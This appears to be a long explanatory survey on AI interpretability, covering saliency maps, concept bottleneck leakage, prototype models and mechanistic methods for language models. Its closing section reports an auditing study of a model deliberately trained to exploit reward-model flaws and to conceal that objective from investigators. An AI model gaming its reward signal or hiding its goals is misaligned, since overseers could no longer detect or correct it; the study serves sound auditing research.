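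Whether the readable model is worth using also depends on who bears the damage. If the lender would bear only $10 million of the $40 million, and wrongly refused applicants would bear the rest, a detection advantage of 30 percentage points saves the lender $0.3 million a year. The lender will choose the opaque model to avoid losing $1 million in accuracy, even though the readable model would prevent $1.2 million of damage overall.

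## Which finds more shortcuts in image models, built-in concepts or heat maps?

The previous section compared accuracy on tables in which every column has a meaning. An X-ray instead consists of tens of thousands of pixels. A developer could fit an additive model to them and print a curve for each one, but a radiologist would learn nothing from the curves, because the same pixel can fall on a rib in one patient and on lung tissue in the next.

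Developers have two main ways to look for shortcuts in neural networks for images. They can train an ordinary network and then draw heat maps of the pixels that mattered, or they can build the network so that it first identifies features people can name, such as a bone spur, and bases its answer on those. Heat maps have helped researchers expose real shortcuts in X-ray models, whereas the best evidence for built-in concepts comes from a shortcut that researchers planted.

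### What a heat map calculates

Heat maps, also called saliency maps, are feature attributions for pixels. The simplest version uses the gradient:

$$E(x)=\frac{\partial S(x)}{\partial x}$$

Here $x$ is the image and $S(x)$ is the network's score for, say, pneumonia. A pixel gets a large value if a slight change in its brightness would change the score a lot. Variants include SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image, and guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it works back through the network.

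If a heat map reflects what a network has learned, it should change when the network's learned weights are erased. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, starting at the output and working back to the input. Plain gradient maps changed, as did maps from GradCAM, which uses one of the network's last layers. Maps from guided backpropagation barely changed, even when the whole network was random. In maps from integrated gradients, a viewer could still make out the bird in the photograph after several blocks of layers had been randomized.

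In a second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels and let networks memorise them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, yet guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit. The maps that failed these tests looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without any trained model. An outline of a bird seems like a good explanation because people would look at the bird too, even though it doesn't show how the model reached its answer.

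*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results depend on the images used. Guided backpropagation passed when the pictures had two objects, only one of which determined the label. The earlier failures may therefore be partly due to photographs with one prominent object, which almost any method would outline. But passing shows only that a map depends on the network, not that a person could use it to find a fault.

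### Shortcuts the user does not suspect

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted shortcuts in training images to test whether after-the-fact explanations could detect them. In hand X-rays, for example, they pasted a hospital tag onto every training image of a child who had not reached puberty. Other networks learned to rely on a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. The researchers counted a network as faulty only if adding the shortcut to other images switched its prediction to the linked category more than 85% of the time.

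Heat maps of the faulty network highlighted the tag when an X-ray contained it. On a scale where 1 means identical, the maps' similarity to a perfect map of the tag was between 0.65 and 0.81, depending on the method. But maps of a sound network, which ignored the tag, scored between 0.46 and 0.61, so a user could easily have mistaken the sound network for a faulty one. All the methods worked poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

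A user who does not suspect the tag may look only at X-rays without one. On these X-rays, three of the four methods produced maps for the faulty network that were only weakly similar to those for the sound network. The maps therefore showed some sign of a difference, but a real user has no sound network to compare against and would not know what the difference meant.

The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some got a warning about possible shortcuts. The table shows the median ratings.

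| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept test (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, people who saw heat maps rated the faulty model a point lower than the sound one. The heat maps helped somewhat, but the faulty model's rating of 3 was still the middle of the scale, and Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation led unwarned users to reject it. Among warned users, only those who used TCAV rejected it. TCAV is a post hoc method that measures how much a trained network's output depends on a concept the user has chosen, such as stripes, so it can only help users confirm a problem they already suspect.

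*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to score explanations and argues that some explanations may reveal unsuspected shortcuts after all. However, heat maps did not significantly reduce the harm from biased predictions in the trial with hospital clinicians.

### The letters on COVID-19 X-rays

Heat maps did better in a case where researchers had good reason to be suspicious. In 2020, several groups reported that neural networks could accurately detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks the same way to find out what such networks learned.

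The usual training data encouraged shortcuts. The 408 positive images came from scientific publications and websites, while the 112,120 negative images came from a single US hospital, so any consistent difference between the two sources would predict the disease. The network did well on new images from the same sources but lost half its predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. The researchers also tried a simpler model, a logistic regression on 1,024 features extracted by another network, and its performance fell in the same way.

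This external test showed that something was wrong, and heat maps suggested what it was. They often highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, which differed in style between the sources. They also highlighted the diaphragm and the edges of the image, where radiologists do not usually look for COVID-19. As another check, the researchers trained a network to make negative X-rays look positive. It changed the lungs, as it should, but also the letters and the borders.

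DeGrave and colleagues then edited the X-rays to test these suspicions. They swapped the letters between a positive and a negative image. By their figures, this multiplied the network's estimated odds of COVID-19 by about a million for the negative image and divided them by about 280 for the positive one. Moving the shoulders in a negative image up to its top corners multiplied the odds by about 700. Both edits changed the odds much more than moving random patches of the same size did.

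The external test alone would have missed part of the problem, because patients' shoulder position also differed between positive and negative images in Valencia. That shortcut could therefore have improved the network's score there too. The researchers conclude that only a minority of the network's performance came from real signs of the disease.

Unlike the participants in the 2022 experiment, they knew how others had assembled the data, had a poor external result to explain, and could edit an image and rerun the network. They formed hypotheses from the heat maps, then used the edits to find out which were right.

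A developer can also search the data for shortcuts before explaining any diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers that each detect one kind of shortcut. If such a classifier can tell positive from negative images, the shortcut is present. The method found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public collection of COVID-19 X-rays, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated. The sharpness differences resemble the blur that heat maps failed to reveal in the planted tests. However, a developer has to think of each kind of shortcut before building a classifier for it.

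### Networks that name what they see

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, divide a network into two parts:

$$\hat c=g(x),\qquad \hat y=f(\hat c)$$

The first part, $g$, turns the image $x$ into scores $\hat c$ for a fixed list of concepts, such as bone spurs or a narrow joint space. The second part, $f$, computes the prediction $\hat y$ from those scores alone. This layer of scores is the concept bottleneck. To train the model, a developer needs images that experts have labelled with both the concepts and the answer.

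The developer can train each part separately on the experts' labels (independent training), or train $g$ first and then train $f$ on its scores (sequential training). In joint training, both parts learn together by minimising

$$L_Y\bigl(f(g(x)),y\bigr)+\lambda\sum_j L_{C_j}\bigl(g_j(x),c_j\bigr)$$

where the first term penalises wrong answers and the second penalises wrong concept scores. A small $\lambda$ lets the network neglect the concepts if that improves its answers.

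A radiologist can correct a concept's score and see the effect at once. Suppose a model rates arthritis as $0.3+1.0\times\text{spur}+1.5\times\text{narrowing}$. It scores a patient 0.9 for a bone spur and 0.2 for narrowing, so the rating is 1.5. If the radiologist sees that the "spur" is only a flaw in the image and sets its score to 0, the rating drops to 0.6. A heat map might highlight the same spot, but the radiologist couldn't use it to correct the mistake.

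Koh and colleagues tested the design on 36,369 knee X-rays, where the networks used ten concepts to rate arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3. They also tested it on 11,788 bird photographs, where the networks used 112 concepts to choose among 200 species.

| Model | Typical error, arthritis grade | Wrong bird species |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Bottleneck, joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
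| Bottleneck, sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Bottleneck, independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |

The bottleneck made predictions no worse on the X-rays but lowered accuracy on the birds by 2 to 7 percentage points. The researchers also tried to recover the concepts from the ordinary networks with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property from a network's internal activations. The probes got 9% of the bird concepts wrong, compared with about 3% for the bottlenecks.

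On the X-rays, correcting two concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. But the corrections came from the experts' recorded labels, so the test assumed that a doctor would notice and fix every mistake, an assumption that experiments with people do little to support.

In the most relevant test for shortcuts, the researchers trained networks on photographs with each bird species pasted onto its own kind of background, then switched the backgrounds. The ordinary network misidentified 63% of the birds, against 48% to 50% for the bottlenecks. Concepts helped because many species share features such as black wings, so each feature appeared against many backgrounds during training. The test shows that a bottleneck can make a network less dependent on a shortcut, but not that anyone would discover the shortcut by reading the concept scores. Koh and colleagues also do not expect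 every list of concepts to offer the same protection.

### When a concept score contains something else

The first part of a bottleneck model is still an opaque network, and its scores can carry information that the concepts' names do not describe, which researchers call leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a task in which the answer is yes if at least one of two concepts is present. In this medical version with invented scores, a patient has arthritis if the X-ray shows a bone spur, a narrow joint space or both.

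| Bone spur | Narrow joint | Arthritis | Clean spur score | Leaky spur score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.9 | 0.9 |

If a score above 0.5 means "spur", both sets of scores are always right about the spur. But the leaky score also reveals the diagnosis, since every patient above 0.25 has arthritis. Suppose the second part of the model has learned to use that cut-off. A radiologist looks at the patient in the second row, confirms that there is no spur, as the score of 0.4 already indicated, and changes the score to 0. The model then wrongly predicts that the patient doesn't have arthritis.

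Parisini and colleagues measure leakage for concept $i$ as

$$\text{CTL}_i=\max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat c_i,y)-I(c_i,y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

$I$ is the information that the score $\hat c_i$ or the true concept $c_i$ gives about the answer $y$, and $H(y)$ is the total uncertainty about $y$. If the four kinds of patient are equally common, knowing whether there is a spur removes 38% of that uncertainty. The leaky score removes all of it, so its leakage is 1 − 0.38 = 0.62.

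*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a network that classifies people as male or female and encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young". A network could encode a hospital tag in its score for bone spurs in the same way, and a reader would see only a slightly raised score.

Leakage also occurs outside invented examples. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained knee models with only one concept each. For one of the ten concepts, predicting arthritis from the concept's true value gave a typical error of 0.80. The jointly trained model with only that concept had an error of 0.44, almost as low as the 0.42 with all ten, so most of its information about arthritis must have come from something other than the concept. Independent training avoided this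 problem, with an error of 0.79.

Margeloiu and colleagues also drew heat maps for individual concepts in the bird models. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg colour" did not focus on the leg, even with independent training. This may be partly because Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same concept labels, so a network could recognise the species and infer the colour of its legs. A developer who checks a bottleneck with heat maps is relying on post hoc explanation, and Margeloiu and colleagues accept that the maps may be misleading.

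### How far researchers have reduced leakage

Accuracy is a poor guide to leakage. Parisini and colleagues compared two models trained on the same artificial data. Both predicted the concepts and the answer with at least 99% accuracy. When they replaced all the concept scores with the true values, one model reached the highest accuracy those values allowed, while the other fell 30 percentage points below that limit.

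Leakage was higher when training put little weight on the concepts, when scores could take a wide range of values, and when the list of concepts was incomplete. In seven of nine comparisons, it was also higher when the second part of the model was too simple for the task. Making that part linear so that people can read its weights may therefore make the concept scores less trustworthy.

The surest way to prevent leakage is to train the parts independently and round each score to yes or no, which rules leakage out by design. But the model can then use only the information in the concepts. After the researchers removed a large share of the concepts from a bird dataset and a skin-lesion dataset, even perfect knowledge of the remaining ones gave the right answer only about 84% of the time. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) considers a less drastic remedy, training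 each score to keep information about its own concept and discard the rest.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is useful because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. With only 22 bird concepts, a model without leakage identified 48% of the birds correctly. A model with 500 extra, unnamed values reached 73%. Its training also penalised wrong answers when the model was given the true concepts, so it still responded properly to corrections. For a typical species, the two models shared 4.3 of their five most important inputs, about as many as two leak-free models shared.

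This is a good argument for using such models when accuracy matters most, but a weaker one for using them to find shortcuts. The extra 25 points come from information that nobody has named, so a reader cannot tell whether it is, say, the shape of a tail or the background. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that shortcuts are a legitimate concern but considers them a problem of neural networks in general, and does not try to show that these models avoid them. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with a built-in concept layer, which also leaves room for unnamed information.

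Leakage scores also need careful reading. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) tested its measure mainly on artificial data and left real datasets to future work. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports scores for four designs, each from one training run. A standard bottleneck scored 0.052 on the measure in the equation above, and two designs with richer concept scores scored about 0.10. The fourth design scored only 0.002, but it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts, so there was little need for its concept scores to carry extra information.

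### "This looks like that"

Prototype models offer built-in explanations without a list of concepts. During training, the network learns a set of prototypes for each category and matches each one to a patch of a training image. To classify a new image, it compares every part of the image with the prototypes and bases its answer on the similarity scores. A user can see the matching patches side by side, such as a wing in the new image next to a similar wing from a training image.

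However, the network compares its own internal representations of the patches, and these can differ from what people see. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021) found that ordinary JPEG compression could drastically lower the network's similarity score for two patches that looked alike to a person. If one hospital compressed its X-rays more than another, a prototype model could use the difference as a shortcut, and the patches on the screen would not reveal it.

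The opposite mistake also occurs. *This looks like what?* (2025), a review of these models, reproduces a case in which a bird classifier gave similarity scores of 0.960 to 0.993 to patches that may look quite different to people. The review calls the problem unresolved. In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023), people compared prototypes with matching image regions in 1,156 pairs. All but one of the newer designs produced less convincing matches than the original design.

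### A comparison nobody in these studies made

The letters and shoulder positions on COVID-19 X-rays are the only shortcuts in these studies that researchers discovered in realistic models and then confirmed, and they used heat maps to do it. Bottlenecks reduced the effect of a planted background, but no one used concept scores or prototypes to discover a shortcut they had not planted. This difference may be due as much to opportunity as to the methods, because other groups had built ordinary networks, and DeGrave and colleagues set out to check those.

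None of the studies gave people a heat map and a concept bottleneck for the same task and the same shortcut. Researchers could easily extend the 2022 experiment by planting a hospital tag in the knee X-rays, training an ordinary network and a bottleneck on them, and counting how many radiologists noticed the problem without a warning. The bottleneck should have the advantage if the tag makes it predict a bone spur that the radiologist can see isn't there, but it would have none if the tag only raises the bone spur score from 0.1 to 0.4.

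## How does mechanistic interpretability explain a language model, and how faithful is the result?

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and repeatedly predicts the next one. It has neither the labelled columns of a credit file nor a fixed list of concepts like those for knee X-rays. SHAP could estimate how much each token contributed to a prediction, but it would not show how the model got from the tokens to the prediction. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain those steps.

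Most language models are transformers. A transformer holds a long list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues explain in *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026):

$$x^{l+1}=x^{l}+a^{l}+m^{l}$$

Here $x^l$ is the stream when it enters layer $l$. The attention heads contribute $a^l$, which brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP block contributes $m^l, which it computes separately for each token. Each of the block's thousands of neurons computes one number, its activation, then multiplies a fixed list of numbers by it and adds the result to the stream. Researchers can therefore isolate or remove what any part adds. But they cannot plot each part's effect as a curve, as they could for an additive model, because what a part adds depends on what the earlier layers added.

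### Probes

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model detects that it is talking to a child. They collect messages from children and adults, record the activations $h$ in one layer, and train a probe to tell the two groups apart. A simple probe computes a weighted sum of the activations, $w\cdot h$, and classifies the message as a child's if the sum is high enough. If the probe works on new messages, that layer contains information about whether the user is a child.

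Even when a probe finds information inside a model, the model may not use it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues recommend using probes to suggest hypotheses, which researchers should then test in other ways. They also prefer simple probes, because a complicated one can compute the answer itself or even learn it from noise.

One such test erases what the probe found and reruns the model:

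$$\tilde h=h-\frac{h\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

If $h$ is (3, 4) and $w$ is (1, 0), erasure leaves (0, 4), and the probe has nothing left to detect. If the model now gives a child the answer it would give an adult, it probably used the erased information. If its answer stays the same, it may have stored the information in a second place. Erasure can also damage other information that overlaps with $w$, and that damage could be what changed the answer.

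A probe detects only what someone chose to look for. The concept tests that helped forewarned users reject a faulty dog-breed classifier have the same limit. For a known concern, though, a probe is often the best tool. Barez and colleagues report that probes have outperformed sparse autoencoders at detecting chosen concepts.

### Sparse autoencoders

Anthropic (2023), which develops the language model Claude, argued against reading neurons one by one when researchers don't know what to look for, because many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated things. In the image model Inception v1, for instance, one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons, so that each neuron takes part in several concepts.

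A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this mixing. It is a second network that rewrites the activations $h$ as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Training minimises

$$\mathcal L=\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i |z_i|,\qquad \hat h=\sum_i z_i d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $z_i$ is how active the feature is, and $\lambda$ sets the price of activity. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises the use of many features.

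For example, an autoencoder with three features, whose directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), can rebuild a layer's two activations (3, 4) exactly by using 3 of the first feature and 4 of the second, or 5 of the third alone. If $\lambda$ is 1, the loss is 7 for the first option and 5 for the second, so training pushes the autoencoder towards the single feature. Lowering that feature's activity to 4.5 reduces the loss further, to 4.75, with 0.25 from the error and 4.5 from the penalty. The penalty therefore makes the autoencoder understate how active its features are, which newer designs are meant to correct.

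Researchers name a feature by looking at the passages that activate it most, often with another language model's help. But a feature can fail to activate on some of the text its name describes. Barez and colleagues describe a feature for words that start with S that stays inactive on "short" because a separate feature represents that word instead. A company that monitored a "medical advice" feature could miss some medical advice for the same reason.

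An autoencoder can reveal a concept that nobody thought to probe for. Like a probe, though, it shows only that the information is present.

### Changing the model's internal state

To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers change it and watch the output. In activation patching, they run the model on one prompt but replace some of its activations with those from another:

$$s_S(x)=M\bigl(f(x)\bigr)-M\bigl(f(x_{[S\leftarrow\tilde h]})\bigr)$$

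Here $f$ is the model, $S$ is the part researchers replace, $\tilde h$ is its replacement, and $M$ measures the output. Suppose the prompt is "The capital of France is" and $M$ is the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome". $M$ is 6 for this prompt and −5 for the same prompt about Italy. If patching one part from the Italian run into the French one lowers $M$ to −2, the effect is 8 out of a possible 11, so that part must carry much of the information about which country the prompt names.

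Researchers can also set a feature to a chosen level. In a version of Claude described on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Anthropic set a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge artificially high. Such a change can show that a feature is able to steer the output, but the effect at that level may not reflect the feature's ordinary role.

A circuit is a set of model parts and connections that account for a behaviour. One of the best-understood circuits lets a small transformer predict C after reading the sequence A B C A B. One attention head adds information about each token to the position after it, so the position of C records that B came before. At the second B, a head in the next layer uses that record to find C and raises C's score as the next token. Disabling these heads impairs the behaviour, and in a two-layer model without MLP blocks the circuit is enough to produce it.

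Larger models rarely divide so neatly. Barez and colleagues say that a circuit typically explains 60% to 80% of the variation in a behaviour, though they cite no study for the range. One obstacle is that two parts may do the same job. Kadem and Zheng point out that removing either one then has little effect, so both look unimportant until someone removes them together.

### Attribution graphs

Finding a circuit by patching every connection is slow, and the parts it identifies may be whole MLP blocks that nobody can interpret. Attribution graphs use labelled features instead. To build one, researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder but imitates the MLP blocks. At each layer, it computes sparse features from the residual stream and uses them to reproduce what the MLP blocks in that layer and later ones would add. Researchers then substitute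 the transcoder for those blocks to get a replacement model.

For a single prompt, the researchers then freeze the original model's attention patterns and the factors that rescale its activations. The direct effect of one feature on another becomes a simple product:

$$A_{s\to t}=z_s\times w_{s\to t}$$

If, on a given prompt, a "France" feature has an activation of 2 and its connection to a "Paris" feature has a strength of 1.5, it adds 2 × 1.5 = 3 to the "Paris" feature's input. An attribution graph maps the strongest of these links from the prompt to the answer.

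Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph doesn't explain how they formed. In the A B C A B example, it could show that information about C reached the last position, but not why an attention head fetched it from C's position. The graph is best treated as a proposed sequence of steps, which researchers can test by suppressing the "France" features in the original model and checking whether "Paris" is no longer the top prediction.

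### How much the explanation leaves out

The researchers also add a correction at each layer for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. With these corrections and the frozen values, the replacement model matches the original exactly on that prompt. The match is not evidence that the features are right, because the corrections would produce it with any features.

A harder test uses only the transcoder's reconstructions. According to Barez and colleagues, the most likely next token in an 18-layer model then stayed the same on only about half the prompts from a large collection of text. Some of the changes may be harmless, such as "big" for "large", and a less strict measure might give a better result. Larger models have been tested much less, partly because training transcoders for them takes so much computing. For Gemma-2-9B, a medium-sized open model, it took about 3,844 hours of computing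 on Nvidia's H100 chips.

For sparse autoencoders, researchers often report how much of the model's performance survives when they substitute the reconstructed activations:

$$\text{loss recovered}=\frac{L_{\text{rebuilt}}-L_{\text{removed}}}{L_{\text{original}}-L_{\text{removed}}}$$

$L$ is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. Suppose it is 2.0 for the original model, 10.0 with the layer's activations removed, and 2.4 with the activations rebuilt by the autoencoder. The autoencoder has recovered 95% of the loss, but the model's loss is still 20% higher than before. The percentage is high mainly because removing a whole layer's activations does so much damage. Also, an average over ordinary text would hardly change if the missing part mattered only in rare cases, where hidden faults are likely to be.

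### Explanations of untrained networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had tested many regions without allowing for chance results. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, see the same problem in interpretability research. Feature attribution, probes, sparse autoencoders and even some causal analyses can give plausible explanations of networks whose weights are random.

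A network with random weights can preserve patterns that were already in the text. Every "bank" enters the network as the same list of numbers, so an autoencoder may find a clear "bank" feature in a network that has learned nothing. Finding such a feature in a trained model therefore doesn't show that training produced it. To see what training added, researchers can run the same analysis on a random network and compare the results.

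The results also depend on chance in the autoencoder's training. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers retrain an autoencoder on the same data with a different random seed, often fewer than half of its features reappear. Common, clear features tend to reappear, while rare ones vary. This is a serious weakness when looking for behaviour triggered by a single unusual phrase, because the relevant feature would probably be rare.

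### Two circuits for one behaviour

Even a circuit that passes a strict test may not be the only circuit that does. Suppose a small network must answer yes when exactly one of two conditions holds. It could check that at least one holds but not both, or it could check for the first without the second, then for the second without the first. The network might contain both procedures, either of which is enough to produce the right answer.

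Suppose a network contains two procedures that can each produce the same answers. One researcher disables everything except the first, another disables everything except the second, and both find that the answers stay the same. Each has found a circuit that is sufficient for the behaviour, but their accounts of how the network works are incompatible. Neither circuit is necessary, but the researchers would discover this only if each also disabled the circuit they had found.

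Méloux and colleagues call this a question of identifiability, meaning whether the evidence can single out one explanation, and consider it critical to understanding the field's false discoveries. Kadem and Zheng recount similar results in real networks, where very different attention patterns produced identical predictions. The two procedures in the example agree on every input, so choosing the wrong one does no harm, but two circuits that agree only on a researcher's test prompts could lead to different predictions about an untested prompt.

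Barez and colleagues want researchers to report how complete and stable their explanations are, whether the model parts identified cause the behaviour, and whether people can use the result. Among other measures, they propose counting how many more errors people fix with an explanation than without one. This is expensive because it requires experiments with people.

### The same faults as SHAP and heat maps, and one advantage

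Many of these problems also affect the explanations of credit and image models.

| Problem | SHAP and heat maps | Internal methods |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible results from an untrained network | Guided backpropagation still outlines the object | Autoencoders still find features that look meaningful |
| A match that the method guarantees | SHAP's shares always add up to the output | Corrections make the replacement model agree on the prompt |
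| Results that vary with arbitrary choices | Two good SHAP tools shared 1.8 of four reasons on complex credit models | Often fewer than half of an autoencoder's features survive a new seed |
| Tests in unrealistic conditions | SHAP can score applicants who cannot exist | Setting a part to zero can create activations that never normally occur |

Internal methods have an advantage when the suspected cause is not part of the input. DeGrave and colleagues could test whether a COVID-19 model relied on the letters in an X-ray because they could swap the letters. But a language model might infer that a user is a child from spelling, a mention of homework and a dozen other clues. Deleting one clue leaves the rest, and rewriting the whole message changes much more than the clues. A researcher can instead erase the inference inside the model, leaving the message unchanged, and see whether the answer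 changes.

Intervening in the original model also reduces the harm from a wrong explanation, because changing a mislabeled feature will often fail to have the predicted effect. This requires access to the model's activations, which developers have but customers and outside critics usually lack.

### Are ordinary neurons readable after all?

Sparse autoencoders seem necessary only if neurons are too tangled to read. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire challenged the belief that they are in an essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata helped produce the early evidence for superposition and now thinks that researchers, himself included, misread it. For example, a neuron that responded to both cats and cars was responding to a V shape they share, according to the news article *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier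 to understand* (2026).

In a preliminary check of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Roughly 90% had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

The new figure depends on what counts as one job. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself". Cammarata treats this as one job that spread to neighbouring cases, but someone who saw only the finished neuron could reasonably count several. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages change with such choices and calls the essay a working hypothesis.

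*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper that Cammarata co-wrote, tests whether short descriptions can predict what neurons do. Given a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. That is a fairly easy test, since a passage about Colorado looks nothing like most random passages. In a harder test, the team disabled a neuron and replaced its activations with ones simulated from its description. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The team also accepts that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

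Research outside Goodfire supports part of the argument. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written during a fellowship at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the output. One neuron adds "John" when the model is asked about a password-cracking program (John the Ripper) and when it is asked about the author of a Gospel (John the evangelist), so two activations that seem unrelated have the same effect. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that a model usually spreads a fact over many neurons, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

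Their readings depend on the Jacobian lens, which averages over many positions in a text to estimate how a change inside the model would affect the words it later produces. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that noise from some positions corrupts the average, and describe an improved version of the lens. So even an account of the model's own neurons can contain errors introduced by the tool that translates them into words.

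In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that circuits traced through ordinary neurons needed no more units than circuits traced through autoencoder features. Their method needs no replacement model, which removes one possible source of mismatch between the explanation and the model. However, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

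Critics doubt how much this work explains. In the news article, Chris Potts of Stanford University calls Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings.

### Readable parts and an unreadable whole

If Cammarata is right, the gap between built-in and post hoc transparency is smaller than most researchers have assumed. Rudin objected that an explanation is a second model, which must differ from the original somewhere. A neuron is part of the original model, and its activation helps produce the answer. Researchers would still have to describe the neuron afterwards, and their description could be wrong, just as a doctor could misread an asthma chart.

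Size is the greater obstacle. A scorecard is transparent because a person can work through all of it, but a language model with millions of neurons may be impossible to follow even if each neuron has a clear meaning. Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of activations in the parts of a model they studied, leaving 320 neurons per layer for each token, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. In a model with 40 such layers, a reader would still have 12,800 activations to consider for a single token. That is about three times the number of charts in the hospital readmission model, which nobody could examine in full.

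Larger models may make this worse. In the LessWrong forum post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token grew about twentyfold. Language models could in principle describe all these neurons for us, as the Goodfire team's research agents already do on a smaller scale, but someone would then have to check the descriptions.

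Anthropic's interpretability team once aimed mainly to break models down completely into parts people can understand. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had shifted substantially towards work that could improve safety within about 18 months. It now concentrates on tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour and detecting misconduct that a model's written reasoning does not reveal.

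## Has mechanistic interpretability caught failures that testing missed?

An incomplete explanation of a language model can still lead someone to a fault, so a practical way to judge mechanistic interpretability is to count the faults it finds. That count needs to be compared with what other methods find, because a team that finds a fault by looking inside a model might have found it just as quickly by questioning the model or reading its training data. Researchers have mostly made this comparison on "model organisms", models they deliberately trained to misbehave. Anthropic has also published what it learned by analyzing the internals of its own products.

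### Four teams and a hidden objective

Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second model that scores its answers. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic trained a language model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, such as scoring recipes higher if they include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws. The model also began to exploit flaws that appeared only in the documents, which suggested it had learned a general objective of producing whatever reward models score highly. The researchers also trained it not to reveal this objective.

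Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model and did not find the objective.

The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, but they also searched the training data and tried to trick the model into revealing its fault. Every team that had the weights also had the data, so the experiment cannot show that the autoencoders were necessary. The data was especially useful here because it included the documents used to plant the fault.

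Marks and colleagues also introduced a way to draw out hidden information without looking inside the model. They had the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, because a model trained to keep a secret as the assistant may still reveal it when writing as someone else. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) later compared this method with internal ones on many more models.

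### Fifty-six models that do not confess

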